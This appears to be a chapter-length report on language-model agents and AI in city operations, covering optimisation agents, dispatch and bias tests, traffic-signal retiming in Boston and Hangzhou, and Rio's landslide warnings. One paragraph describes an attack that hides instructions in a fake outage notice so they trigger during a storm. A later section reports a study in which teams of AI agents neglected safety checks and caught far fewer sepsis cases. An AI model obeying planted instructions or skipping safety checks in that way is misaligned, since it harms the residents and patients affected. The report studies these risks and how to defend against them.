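A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and write prose or computer code. Forecasts, fixed rules and optimisers can produce recommendations without a language model, but a language model lets staff use those tools by typing requests in ordinary words. It can also read text that nobody has entered into a form, such as a resident's complaint or a page of a flood procedure. A language-model agent is a system built on such a model that can also query data, call other software and carry out the steps of a task.

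### From a question to a draft order

Suppose an operator types, "Which underpasses in the east could flood before the evening rush, and what can we do?" A language model writes a database query that lists the underpasses and their latest water levels, and searches the city's documents for the procedure on flooded roads. It sends the locations to a forecasting program, then passes the flood probabilities and the number of free pumps to an optimiser. Finally, it drafts the order to the drainage department. In a good design, the numbers come from the gauges, the forecast and the optimiser, while the model chooses the tools and writes up the results.

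In *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, Han, Ning and colleagues (2025) divide the work of urban agents into five components. Sensing collects readings, maps, images and text and converts them into a form the model can use. Memory stores live conditions, maps and documents, and retrieves what is relevant to the question. Reasoning breaks the task into steps. Execution carries out the steps in software, for example by writing a report, or through equipment such as traffic lights. Learning adjusts the agent using simulations or feedback from the city. Han and colleagues warn that feedback from cities is often sparse, delayed or biased. For example, a prevented flood can look like a false alarm in the log.

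Language models call an optimiser because they have been worse at the calculation itself. *City-LEO* (Jiao, Sha and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model planned a route through 50 stops without a solver, and its route was 11% worse than the best one. The agent in the sewer study from eastern China also did worse than the optimiser.

### City-LEO: a request becomes a smaller problem

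A bike-share manager who wants more charged e-bikes at two stations would normally need a specialist to turn that wish into mathematics. City-LEO, the agent that Jiao and colleagues built, does the translation. It starts from a model of the whole system that specialists wrote in advance, which works out how many bikes and batteries staff should move at each station to keep the predicted cost as low as possible. The agent then works through these steps:

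1. It matches the request to a subject area, in this case e-bikes.
2. It writes the request as a formula. "More available bikes at stations 1 and 2" becomes "maximise the number of bikes there with at least a medium charge".
3. It searches the trip records for stations that exchange many bikes with those two, and finds stations 4 to 8. It fixes the rest of the city at historical averages, which leaves a much smaller problem.
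4. A commercial solver finds the cheapest plan for the remaining stations. Among equally cheap plans, it picks the one that best meets the request, so the manager's wish comes second to cost.
5. If the plan doesn't improve on past practice, the agent changes the set of stations and tries again. Otherwise it explains the plan in plain words.

Jiao and colleagues tested City-LEO with the language model GPT-4 on records from Pronto, a bike-share scheme in Seattle with 55 stations and 500 bicycles. The 283,143 trips were real, but the researchers simulated the e-bike moves and battery swaps. They wrote 19 requests and ran each one five times.

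The first test compared the agent's formulas with formulas written by people, on a scale where 1 means identical. Without worked examples, the agent scored 0.90 for the text of its code but only 0.61 for the mathematics. Six examples raised the mathematics score to 0.78. The paper's conclusion gives the 0.90, but the lower score matters more to a manager because code can look nearly right and still optimise the wrong thing. City-LEO repairs faulty code until it runs, but a formula that runs can still misstate the request.

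The human formulas have a problem too, because the same one was the correct answer for nine of the 19 requests, including those about market share, order cancellations, quality of service and the area covered. That formula maximises the number of bikes with a medium or high charge. A manager who asked about the area covered could therefore get a plan that concentrates charged bikes in the city centre, and the test would count it as correct.

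The second test compared City-LEO's plans with those from the same optimiser run on the whole city. When the request could be written as a simple sum, City-LEO was about 16% faster on average, saving roughly half a minute on a calculation of about three and a half minutes. In these cases, its plans cost 0.62% more but met the request 2.44% better.

Requests that needed squared terms were harder. In one case the citywide optimiser hadn't finished after an hour, while City-LEO took between 95 and 625 seconds. But City-LEO's plans cost up to 12% more, and in five of the eight tests they did worse on the goal the user had asked for, in some cases worse than the unfinished citywide plan.

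Both systems also used the same cost-prediction component, which was 94% accurate on its training data and 58% accurate on new data. Since they shared it, the comparison couldn't show how much that weakness would affect a real operator. Jiao and colleagues also didn't compare City-LEO with a specialist using ordinary tools, or with a simple rule such as keeping the ten nearest stations. Their results show that a language model can shrink a planning problem, but not whether a city would get better service.

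Later work supports keeping an established planner at the centre. *Bridging Policy and Real-World Dynamics* (2026) used e-scooter data from Chicago to test a model that adjusts an existing plan after a surge in demand or a vehicle failure. The model did better when it started from that plan than when it wrote a new one. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (Wang and Li, 2025), a review of the wider field, lists the unstable translation of words into mathematics among the field's main unsolved problems.

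### What cities have switched on

Hangzhou's City Brain is the best-known centre to adopt a language model. According to *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025), published on the city's portal, the city launched version 3.0 on 31 March 2025 and brought in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. Most of the uses the portal lists serve residents directly. A virtual police officer guides people through household registration, and other assistants answer questions about medical insurance and advise on sleep disorders. The sleep assistant had 1.8 million users.

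The system on the list that comes closest to proactive operation monitors geological surveys for construction risks. It had covered 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 alerts. The portal doesn't show how many alerts were correct or what anyone did about them, and it doesn't attribute the system to DeepSeek-R1.

Zhu (2025) gave a different account in a local newspaper in April, reporting that the city had "announced plans to develop" version 3.0. Zhu described the system then running as having 25 uses and 475 indicators of the city's condition. The new version was to become an "urban intelligent entity" that perceives its surroundings, decides for itself and acts proactively. Zhu's examples are again assistants for residents. One is the sleep adviser, which handles 17,000 consultations a day with a reported accuracy of 90%, though Zhu doesn't explain what counts as accurate. The other cut the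 average civil-affairs consultation from ten minutes to under one.

Neither account gives a measured result for the command centre or cites an outside evaluation, though the services may be useful. The version number is also a poor guide to what changed, because *Intelligent platform helps Chinese cities go digital* (2020) reports that Alibaba Cloud had already announced a City Brain 3.0 in June 2020.

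Other Chinese cities moved just as quickly. The Longgang district of Shenzhen installed DeepSeek-R1 on its own systems in early February 2025 to support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to China Daily (2025), a state newspaper. That figure is the number of people with access and does not measure whether their decisions improved. *AI 'employees' help streamline city services* (Wang, 2025), in the same newspaper, reported that members of the public had mixed feelings about the rush.

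In the United States, the pressure to use AI comes from staff shortages. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 774 emergency call centres in which one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022. It also cites a federal agency's record of AI already sorting non-emergency calls. The use of AI in emergency dispatch itself is still mostly experimental.

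### Tests on emergency dispatch

Adhipradhana, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *DispatchRAG*, tested whether models could choose the right response to a car crash from dashcam video. They labelled 500 clips by hand, using Japanese traffic law and ambulance protocols. In their own system, one model describes the scene, a search tool retrieves the relevant rules from a set of 19 passages, and a second model assigns one of four urgency levels and decides whom to send. Three other models received the video frames and the same rules and did the whole task in one step.

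The staged system chose the correct urgency level in 47% of clips, against 23–35% for the others. Random guessing among four levels would score 25%. The decision on whether to send an ambulance shows what kind of errors the models made:

| Method | Ambulance sent, none needed (180 clips) | Ambulance needed, none sent (320 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| DispatchRAG | 58 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 115 | 25 |
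| GPT-5.4-mini | 146 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 175 | 4 |
| Send one to every crash | 180 | 0 |

The last row was calculated separately from the experiment. Adhipradhana and colleagues call DispatchRAG the safest system because it avoids sending ambulances everywhere, but that conclusion depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with sending an ambulance to every crash, DispatchRAG saves 122 needless trips and leaves 62 people without an ambulance they need. If missing one of those people is more than twice as bad as a needless trip, the city does better by sending an ambulance to every crash. A needless trip can delay help for somebody else, but twice as bad is still a low threshold. The test used lighter versions of the models, so the strongest current ones may do better. No human dispatcher took the test.

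Language models seem to do better with written or spoken accounts. *DispatchMAS* (2025) summarises earlier studies that found moderate to strong agreement between language models' triage and paramedics' decisions.

Guey and colleagues tested whether a detail about a person changes the priority that language models give an emergency call. They wrote 15 calls to the police, about incidents as minor as a stranger asking for directions and as serious as a hostage-taking. Each call had two versions that differed only in that detail. In the calls about religion, for example, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other didn't. Eleven models, told to judge only the incident, gave each version one of five priority levels, in English and in Mandarin, for 19,800 answers in all.

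Guey and colleagues found that details such as a person's religious appearance, gender or race made little difference to the priority language models gave a call when it clearly described a serious or a trivial event. When the severity was ambiguous, these details changed the priority, and religious appearance had the largest effect. Gender had a much larger effect in Mandarin than in English, while race had a larger effect in English, so a city can't rely on an audit done in another language. Studies have also found bias in human dispatchers, but Guey and colleagues didn't compare the models with them. A city could use their method as a cheap test on its own calls before buying a system.

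### Tests on traffic signals

Specialist software still has a stronger case than language models for routine signal timing. The review *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports using language models to access data, interpret incidents, suggest strategies, explain decisions and adjust a controller's settings within limits. It doesn't find them better at control than optimisation or other established methods.

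Language models are more promising for rare events, because nobody has written a rule for them. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei and Yang (2026) put a language model on top of an ordinary signal controller in a simulation and tested it on situations such as an approaching ambulance. In very heavy traffic, the controller alone delayed the ambulance by 97.6 seconds. With the full method and DeepSeek-V3, the delay fell to 5.2 seconds, and to zero when the same incident recurred. With ChatGPT-4o, it was 71 seconds the first time and 6.3 the second.

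A version without step-by-step reasoning was less reliable. In moderate traffic, the ambulance was slightly slower than under the ordinary controller, at 11–12 seconds compared with 9. On a percentage score for elderly people crossing the road, this version scored between 4% and 16%, compared with 30% for the ordinary controller and at least 84% for the full method. A city could easily buy the weaker version without knowing it, because both would use the same language model.

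The models' explanations need checking as well. According to *ProcessLight* (2026), most language-model traffic-signal controllers learn from the final result or the chosen action, so their reasoning is weakly supervised. A controller can therefore choose a sensible green light but give a bad explanation for it, and an operator who trusts that explanation may be misled the next time.

### Failures that fixed rules don't have

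A fixed rule is predictable and easy to check, but it doesn't help with an unforeseen combination of events, such as a lorry shedding its load in a flooded tunnel during a football match. A language model can at least read the reports, find the relevant procedures and suggest a response. That flexibility also allows errors that a fixed rule can't make.

The most obvious new risk is that a language model can invent facts. In one of Adhipradhana and colleagues' clips, two cars touch lightly and the right response is to send only the police. Two of the models described a severe element that wasn't in the video, and sent more than the police. A rule-based system can act on a faulty sensor reading, but it can't invent a casualty. DispatchRAG limits the problem by letting its second model cite only the rules that the search retrieved, with observed evidence for each claim. This stops the second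 model from inventing a rule, but if the first model describes a fire that isn't there, the second can still cite a real rule about fires.

Outdated procedures are harder to spot because the text is real. Han and colleagues point out that searching documents by meaning often ignores time and place, so it can return text that is on the right subject but out of date or about another district. A search for "flooded underpass" might return a 2019 procedure that sends the crew to a depot that has since closed. Fixed triggers also go out of date, but an engineer can correct a trigger in one place, while an old document can stay in the database alongside its replacement. Filtering by date and district before searching by meaning would remove many of these errors, as long as somebody labels the documents with both.

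Text from outside the control room creates a security risk because language models receive both instructions and information as text and can confuse them. Han and colleagues describe how an attacker could hide instructions in a fake outage notice, where they might have no effect until a storm or system overload triggers them. False complaints can also mislead software that counts complaints, but that software can't mistake their text for instructions. Tracking where each message came from and checking it against a second source both help. Approval mode also helps if the person approving sees the original message, not only the model's summary.

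### When several agents share the work

A control room might use one agent for drainage, one for traffic and one for messages to residents, much as it seats a representative from each department. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents could get more done than a single agent but behave less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause, using Anthropic's Claude models.

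In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 each already costs $1,445 per patient on average.

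With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents than for a single agent. With two less capable models, the gaps were one and five points. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result for one agent, or for one team on one task, therefore doesn't predict how another team will behave.

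Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Each agent did its own part and left the whole to others, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others are present.

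Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the instructions stressed safety. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements, and one agent checked the complete system, with permission to change anyone's work.

The experiments covered software and consulting proposals, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. But it could occur there if, for example, a drainage agent sent the only pump to one underpass while a traffic agent diverted cars through another. Each agent would have done its own task correctly. A team of software agents would need a person, or at least a system, with the authority of Rio's operations coordinator.

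## Do machine-recommended signal timings reduce traffic delay?

Traffic lights are probably the easiest place in a city to test a machine's recommendations, because a busy junction produces new evidence with every green light and an engineer who dislikes the result can restore the old timings the next day. Flood prevention is harder to test, since nobody can confirm that an underpass would have flooded if a crew hadn't kept it dry. Cities have reported shorter delays both when they followed software's advice on signal timings and when they let software control the lights. The gains at individual junctions look real, though probably smaller than the headline figures, and there is much less evidence for gains across whole cities.

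### What a signal plan sets

A signal plan is the timetable for a set of traffic lights. The cycle length is the time the lights take to run through their full sequence. Each cycle is divided into phases, and in each phase one group of movements, such as north–south traffic, has a green light. The split is the share of the cycle that each phase gets. The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 300 metres apart and cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour, an offset of about 22 seconds lets a driver who sets off as one light turns green reach the next just as it turns green. Engineers can also change the order of the phases, which *A Novel Decentralized Game-Theoretic Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* lists among the settings of a signal controller.

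A few seconds of green can determine whether a queue clears or grows. Suppose a main road crosses a side street, each with one lane of traffic, and the lights have a 90-second cycle. The main road gets 55 seconds of green, the side street gets 25, and changing between phases takes up the other 10. A queue moves off at about one car every two seconds, so the side street can clear 12.5 cars per cycle on average. If 14 arrive, the queue grows by 1.5 cars each cycle. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last driver will need about seven minutes to get through.

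If an engineer moves five seconds of green from the main road to the side street, the side street can clear 15 cars per cycle and its queue never builds up, but drivers on the main road wait longer. When cars arrive evenly and the green is long enough to clear them, the average wait is r² / (2C(1 − q/s)), where r is the red time, C the cycle length, q the arrival rate and s the rate at which a queue leaves on green. With 20 cars per cycle on the main road, lengthening its red from 35 to 40 seconds raises the average wait there from about 12 seconds to 16. The change is worthwhile here, but it would not be if only 8 cars per cycle used the side street, because each of them would save about four seconds and each of the 20 drivers on the main road would lose about as much.

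Working out a good plan takes little more than traffic counts. In 1958 the British researcher F. V. Webster published a formula for the best cycle length, (1.5L + 5)/(1 − Y). L is the time lost to changing phases, and Y is the sum, over the phases, of the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the queue can leave. In the example, L is 10 seconds and Y is 0.76, which gives a cycle of 82 seconds. Dividing the green in proportion to demand then gives the side street 30 seconds, the same as the engineer's choice. Keeping the counts current is harder. According to *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023), many traffic lights run on outdated settings because sensors are expensive and counting cars by hand is slow.

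Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes three main ways cities run their traffic lights. The oldest lights follow fixed plans that engineers drew up from manual counts. Vehicle-actuated lights have detectors, usually under the road, and adjust to whether a car is there. Adaptive signal control uses sensors and algorithms to change the timing at several junctions as traffic changes. About 4–5% of traffic signals in the United States are adaptive, partly because the most common systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction in 2014.

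### How Green Light works out a change from phone data

Google's Project Green Light tries to improve ordinary signal plans without new sensors. Google ran the first pilot in 2021, according to Marini's *How Google uses AI to reduce stop-and-go traffic on your route* (2024). By May 2025 the project was live in 18 cities, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025).

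Google's software first infers the existing plan from the anonymised movements of phones running Google Maps. For example, if queues at one stop line begin to move at 8:00:10, 8:01:40 and 8:04:40, the gaps are 90 and 180 seconds, which suggests a 90-second cycle. Macfarlane (2023) and co-authors built a separate system that estimates the cycle length with one model and the red time of each phase with another, then derives the green times from both. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, Google's software also infers the coordination between neighbouring junctions and whether detectors alter the timing.

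The software then measures how long drivers wait and how often they stop, and looks for a better plan. A typical proposal moves five seconds from one phase to another, or shifts the offset between two junctions. City engineers see the proposal on a dashboard, next to the phases the software has inferred, and accept or reject it. If they accept, they enter the new timings into the city's own system, which can take as little as five minutes.

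Green Light only recommends timings and has no direct connection to the lights. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, formerly Boston's Chief of Streets, says this let the city start within weeks, whereas a fully integrated system would have taken months or years. But someone has to change the timings by hand at a third of the junctions that Boston monitors, because they have no link to its control centre, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025).

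Two weeks after a change, the dashboard shows a report on its effects. Franklin-Hodge found this valuable because Boston, like many cities, had no quick way to measure the results of a retiming. These reports also mean that Google evaluates its own proposals. The project's best-known figure, up to 30% fewer stops, comes from the company's before-and-after analysis of tests in 2022 and 2023. Its figure of up to 10% lower emissions comes from a model that, as Matias notes, treats all traffic as one type of vehicle.

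Fewer stops don't always mean less delay. A driver who stops once for a minute loses three times as much time as one who stops twice for ten seconds each.

### Boston's results

Boston joined Project Green Light in 2024 and has reported its results, including the failures, in unusual detail. By May 2025 its engineers had retimed or coordinated 114 junctions. Delay fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. At Beacham Street and Maffa Way in Charlestown, one of the best sites, delay fell by 24% after engineers improved coordination with nearby signals. INRIX, a traffic data company, evaluated the changes with Google and the city's traffic centre, according to the City of Boston's *Project Green Light*.

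Franklin-Hodge later reported that the city had followed recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions. Delay had fallen by an average of 13% at the junctions it changed, and by 27% at some busy junctions in the Back Bay neighbourhood. Engineers had reversed the change at about a third of locations because it hadn't helped or had made things worse.

The 13% average may or may not include the junctions where the changes were reversed. For example, if 225 junctions (a quarter of 900) were changed and 75 were reversed, 150 kept their new timings. If the 13% describes only those 150, the lasting gain across all 225 is under 9%. If it covers all 225 during the trial, and the 75 did not improve, the 150 must have improved by at least 19.5%, and the lasting gain is at least 13%. Franklin-Hodge's phrase, "modified intersections", fits either reading.

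The effect is smaller again across all 900 junctions. If the 225 junctions had typical delays, total delay at the city's signals fell by about 2% on the first reading and by at least 3% on the second. The true reduction may be larger, because Boston chose congested places.

Reversing the changes that look bad also makes the remaining ones look better than they are. Suppose retiming had no effect, and the measured delay at each junction rose or fell by chance with a standard deviation of 10%. If engineers undid the worst third of the changes, the other two-thirds would still show an average improvement of about 5.5%. To produce a 13% improvement this way, the standard deviation would have to be about 24%, which is a lot for measurements that cover several weeks. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain Boston's result, though it could account for a few percentage points of it.

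The estimate of time saved is another reason for caution. Franklin-Hodge estimates tens of thousands of hours a year. Even 100,000 hours, spread over 225 junctions, is only 1.2 hours per junction per day. If 15,000 vehicles pass through each junction daily, each saves about 0.3 seconds, whereas 13% of a 40-second wait would be about five seconds. The most likely explanation is that many changes apply only at certain hours or to certain directions, so the 13% doesn't describe the whole day. A Seattle engineer gave CBS News the example of shifting four seconds from one street to another at a particular time of day.

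Still, a reversal rate of one in three isn't a bad record, because a poor proposal only lengthens waits at one junction for a few weeks, and engineers can reverse it in minutes. By the cost-loss rule, a city can justify acting on proposals that are much less reliable than the forecasts it would need before sending out a crew.

Some of the benefit in Boston came from finding faults that had little to do with timing. At some junctions, Green Light picked up delay caused by broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured plans, which any engineer with a working detector alarm could also have found. Boston's staff made 81 traditional retimings in the fiscal year of the May 2025 announcement, so Green Light may have roughly doubled the pace of retiming. No published figure compares the gains from its proposals with those from the engineers' own.

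### How a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Boston compared each junction with its own past, so its results can be distorted by regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad spells to be followed by more normal ones. If a junction's delay averages 50 seconds but roadworks, weather and events push it anywhere between 40 and 60 in a given month, software that searches for congestion is most likely to pick it out in a 60-second month. If the delay returns to 50 seconds the next month, the junction shows a 17% improvement even if nobody touched the lights. Boston asked for proposals at congestion hotspots, which makes this error more likely. It probably explains only part of the gain, because Google also chooses junctions by the expected benefit of a new plan, and delays caused by bad timing persist until somebody changes the timing.

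Seasons cause a similar error. A change made in June, with the result measured in July, compares school term with school holidays.

A timing change that reduces delay at one junction can also increase it at another. Franklin-Hodge warns that the queue can move to a junction with less room, where waiting cars block the crossing traffic. Measurements at the first junction alone would show only the improvement. Green Light can coordinate neighbouring signals, but it doesn't analyse a whole corridor or network.

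When new timings make a street faster, it attracts cars from other streets and can encourage people to drive more. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulated this over 60 days in a network with 28 adjustable junctions. When an optimiser set the timings once, seven junctions ended with average delays of 20 to 35 seconds. When it reset them every 15 days, less traffic got through the network and delays at three junctions passed 35 seconds. The paper's own controller, which allows for drivers' responses, left only one junction above 20 seconds. With controllers that used Webster's method, the network carried slightly less traffic than with the one-time optimiser but had fewer congested junctions. In simulation, then, a city that keeps accepting new proposals could end up worse off than one that retimes its lights once. No field study has yet tested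 whether Green Light's repeated proposals have this effect.

A city could deal with most of these problems by postponing some of the changes at random. Boston, which receives a few proposals a week, could hold half of them back for a month and measure how much delay falls at those junctions without any change. If delay fell by 13% at the retimed junctions and by 5% at the others, about 8 percentage points of the reduction would be due to the new timings. This method, called difference-in-differences, would control for regression to the mean and the seasons, but the city would also have to measure neighbouring junctions to find displaced traffic.

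Live experiments on city traffic are feasible. A Google team rerouted a small share of Google Maps drivers in ten US cities to spread traffic more evenly, and published the experiment in *Nature Cities* in June 2026, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The experiment did not change signal timings.

### Why engineers turn proposals down

Some proposals fail because the software infers the signal phases from moving vehicles and occasionally gets them wrong at complex junctions where many roads meet. An engineer who knows the site can see the mistake on the dashboard before anyone acts on the proposal.

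Other proposals would reduce delay for cars but fail to account for pedestrians. Near a busy train station, a longer cycle could move more traffic because the lights would lose less time changing phases, but pedestrians, the street's main users, would wait longer. Boston's standards require at least 20 seconds for a 45-foot crossing, regardless of traffic. If pedestrians cross the main road while the side street has green, the side street's phase can't be shorter than 20 seconds, even at 3 a.m. with no cars on it.

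Engineers in Manchester rejected many of Green Light's proposals because they conflicted with the purpose of the existing timings. Transport for Greater Manchester, the public body that runs about 2,400 signals there, had deliberately timed many of them to favour buses and pedestrians, or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential streets, according to Road Safety GB's *Our aim is to make the network run as efficiently and sustainably* (2023). Software that looks for unnecessary stops will flag these signals as faulty even though they work as the city intends. The agency's reported gains of 9% in the morning peak and 18% in the afternoon came from one junction. Even so, one of its managers credited Green Light with pointing engineers to places where they had "no visibility" before.

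Seattle tried the system at five junctions. According to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *We're reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google*, Google identified the locations, and the city's engineers could reverse any change that didn't work. They reversed at least one change that brought no net benefit.

In all these cases, Green Light had a single objective, fewer stops for personal vehicles, according to Scientific American. Google's product manager told the magazine that the company chose test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, trams and heavily used pedestrian crossings. The early results therefore come from the simplest junctions, and a city should expect to reject more recommendations as it moves to harder ones. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of accuracy, because an engineer may reject a correct calculation for other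 reasons. Franklin-Hodge argues that a smarter AI couldn't settle conflicts between road users, since they are choices about whose time counts. Every city that signs an agreement with Google, as Vancouver has, faces the same choices.

A simple rule sometimes serves pedestrians better than AI. Seattle tried to use AI video analysis to detect crowds at a crossing near its university and lengthen the walk time automatically. The detection worked, but the signal controller couldn't handle several systems at once, so the city never completed a full test. Lessons from the trial contributed to a citywide policy of showing a walk signal with every matching green light, even if nobody has pressed the button, according to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025).

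### Lights that software controls directly

Adaptive control adjusts the lights automatically and continually, within limits that engineers set, whereas Green Light might change a plan once in several months. Adaptive control is less proactive in one respect, because it mostly reacts to cars already on the road, while Green Light removes a recurring delay before the next rush hour. Beijing's Tongzhou district combines several kinds of automatic control. At quiet times each junction adapts separately, between peaks the system links stretches of road into green waves, and at rush hour it coordinates a whole area and diverts traffic around the edge, according to ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*.

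The most closely documented recent trial in the United States covers one junction, the Hub in San Anselmo, California, which is the busiest intersection in Marin County. In August 2025 the town installed a controller there from Roundabout Technologies. Its cameras track cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, and its software simulates the next moments up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowed plans. Time spent at the junction fell by about 30%, saving drivers 91 hours in total, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026).

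The federal summary should have treated those numbers more cautiously. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reported that the 30% came from the supplier's own initial analysis and applied to peak hours. A town official put the saving at more than 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles, or about five seconds each. If that were a 30% reduction, drivers would previously have spent an average of only 17 seconds at the Hub, a short wait for the most congested junction in the county. The two figures are consistent only if the improvement over the whole day was much smaller than 30%. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect and said the town was redoing its traffic study to compare like with like. Residents told him they had noticed the difference, which is weak evidence but does not come from the supplier.

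The controller may still be a good buy. It cost about $30,000 to install and $12,000 a year to run. With 65,000 vehicles a day, saving even one second per vehicle would add up to about 6,600 hours a year, at a running cost of under two dollars per hour saved.

Two other American cities reported improvements on earlier conditions without mentioning a comparison road. Seattle's adaptive system on six signals along one avenue cut average travel times by up to 11% and made them 15–20% more reliable. On Tennyson Road in Hayward, California, westbound morning speeds rose from 16 to 22 miles an hour, according to the City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026). Professor Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that such results all depend on the baseline. His own signal-timing tool cut the time drivers spent at junctions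 in Birmingham, Michigan, by as much as 20%, and he attributes the size of the gain to the town's old fixed-time lights.

The most ambitious estimate comes from a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* of China's 100 most congested cities. According to *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (Critchley, 2025), adaptive signals would shorten trips by 11% at peak times and 8% at other times. The study combined simulation with observed road layouts from OpenStreetMap and traffic speeds from Gaode Map, a Chinese navigation service. The shorter trip times and the annual saving of 31.73 million tonnes of carbon dioxide are therefore forecasts of what would happen if all 100 cities adopted the technology.

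Critchley also mentions real pilots in Hangzhou and Nanchang, which used simpler methods such as Webster's and cut delay by 15%. Better signal timings shorten only the part of a trip lost to delay, so if delay makes up a third of a trip, cutting it by 15% shortens the trip by 5%. A 15% cut in delay would shorten a trip by 11% only if delay made up almost three-quarters of it. The simulated systems would therefore need to cut delay by considerably more than the pilots did, unless the two figures are based on different definitions of delay.

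The study's economic case leaves a wide margin for error, though. It estimates a yearly cost of $1.48 billion and benefits of $31.82 billion. If the real benefits were a quarter as large, they would still be more than five times the cost. Extra traffic drawn in by faster roads would reduce the benefits further.

### Hangzhou's claims

Hangzhou's City Brain is the most famous case of automatic control over a city's traffic lights. CNN (2019) reported that Hangzhou had dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, and that Alibaba credited the system, which by then coordinated more than 1,000 road signals. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* dates the drop to 2016–2018 and credits it mostly to City Brain. The city's own account, in China Services Info's *Tech savvy Hangzhou tries out new City Brain*, is that Hangzhou fell from the top three in 2015 to 48th within a year of the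 pilot's launch in April 2016.

A ranking is a poor measure of either delay or the effect of traffic lights. A city can drop many places because others have become more congested, and if dozens of cities have similar scores, a small improvement can move it a long way. It also matters who compiles the ranking. AutoNavi, which publishes a congestion ranking of 100 Chinese cities, belongs to Alibaba, according to the South China Morning Post's *At 20km/h you are moving only slightly faster than a donkey*. If Hangzhou's position comes from that ranking, Alibaba both built City Brain and owns the company that measured its success.

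Other changes in Hangzhou over the same years could have reduced congestion. The city capped new car registrations from 2014, built roads before hosting the G20 summit in September 2016, and extended its metro in 2017. The road building may also have made traffic unusually bad just before City Brain's launch, which would have exaggerated the later improvement.

A narrower figure is more useful because it covers the roads whose lights City Brain controlled. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reported that the system had controlled the lights at 128 junctions for a year, and that average speeds on those roads rose by 15.3%, which would shorten a journey along them by about 13%. New metro lines and roads would have helped too. Speeds over the same year on similar Hangzhou roads without City Brain would show how much of the gain came from the lights.

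## Can a command centre act before a flood or landslide?

Rio de Janeiro's command centre acts before landslides by sounding sirens on the hillsides once rainfall passes a set level, while people can still leave before the slope gives way. These warnings are easier to judge than flood prevention because a siren doesn't affect whether the slope fails, so the record afterwards shows whether the warning was right.

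### From rain gauge to warning level

In 1996, landslides after more than 350 mm of rain in 48 hours killed 44 people in Rio and destroyed 222 homes, according to RioOnWatch's *Rio de Janeiro’s Landslide Mitigation Tactics, Part 1*. The city's geotechnical institute, Geo-Rio, responded that December with Alerta-Rio, a network of 30 rain gauges that sent readings every 15 minutes. Geo-Rio put instruments on only one slope because equipping all of them would have cost too much. The system therefore has to infer the danger to any particular hill from rainfall.

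A single hour of very heavy rain can be enough to cause a landslide. Days of steady rain can also fill the gaps between soil grains with water, whose pressure reduces the friction between the grains, and then even a moderate shower can cause a landslide. Geo-Rio's rules therefore use the total rainfall over the last hour, the last 24 hours and the last 96 hours, and passing the threshold for any one of them is enough to raise the warning level.

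In *Revisão dos Limiares do Alerta-Rio para Ocorrências de Deslizamentos na Rocinha*, Silva, Leão and colleagues list these thresholds beside the lower ones they propose for Rocinha, Brazil's most populous favela. All figures are in millimetres of rain.

| Rain over the last | Sirens | Official medium / high / very high level | Proposed for Rocinha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 25 / 50 / 80 | 10 / 20 / 50 |
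| 24 hours | 125 | 85 / 140 / 220 | 25 / 50 / 100 |
| 96 hours | 200 | 140 / 220 / 300 | 50 / 100 / 300 |

The official 96-hour levels also require 25, 50 or 100 mm of rain in the latest 24 hours, so that heavy rain three days ago doesn't trigger a warning if the hill has been drying since. The sirens have their own thresholds, which staff combine with a very short-range weather forecast or reports of landslides.

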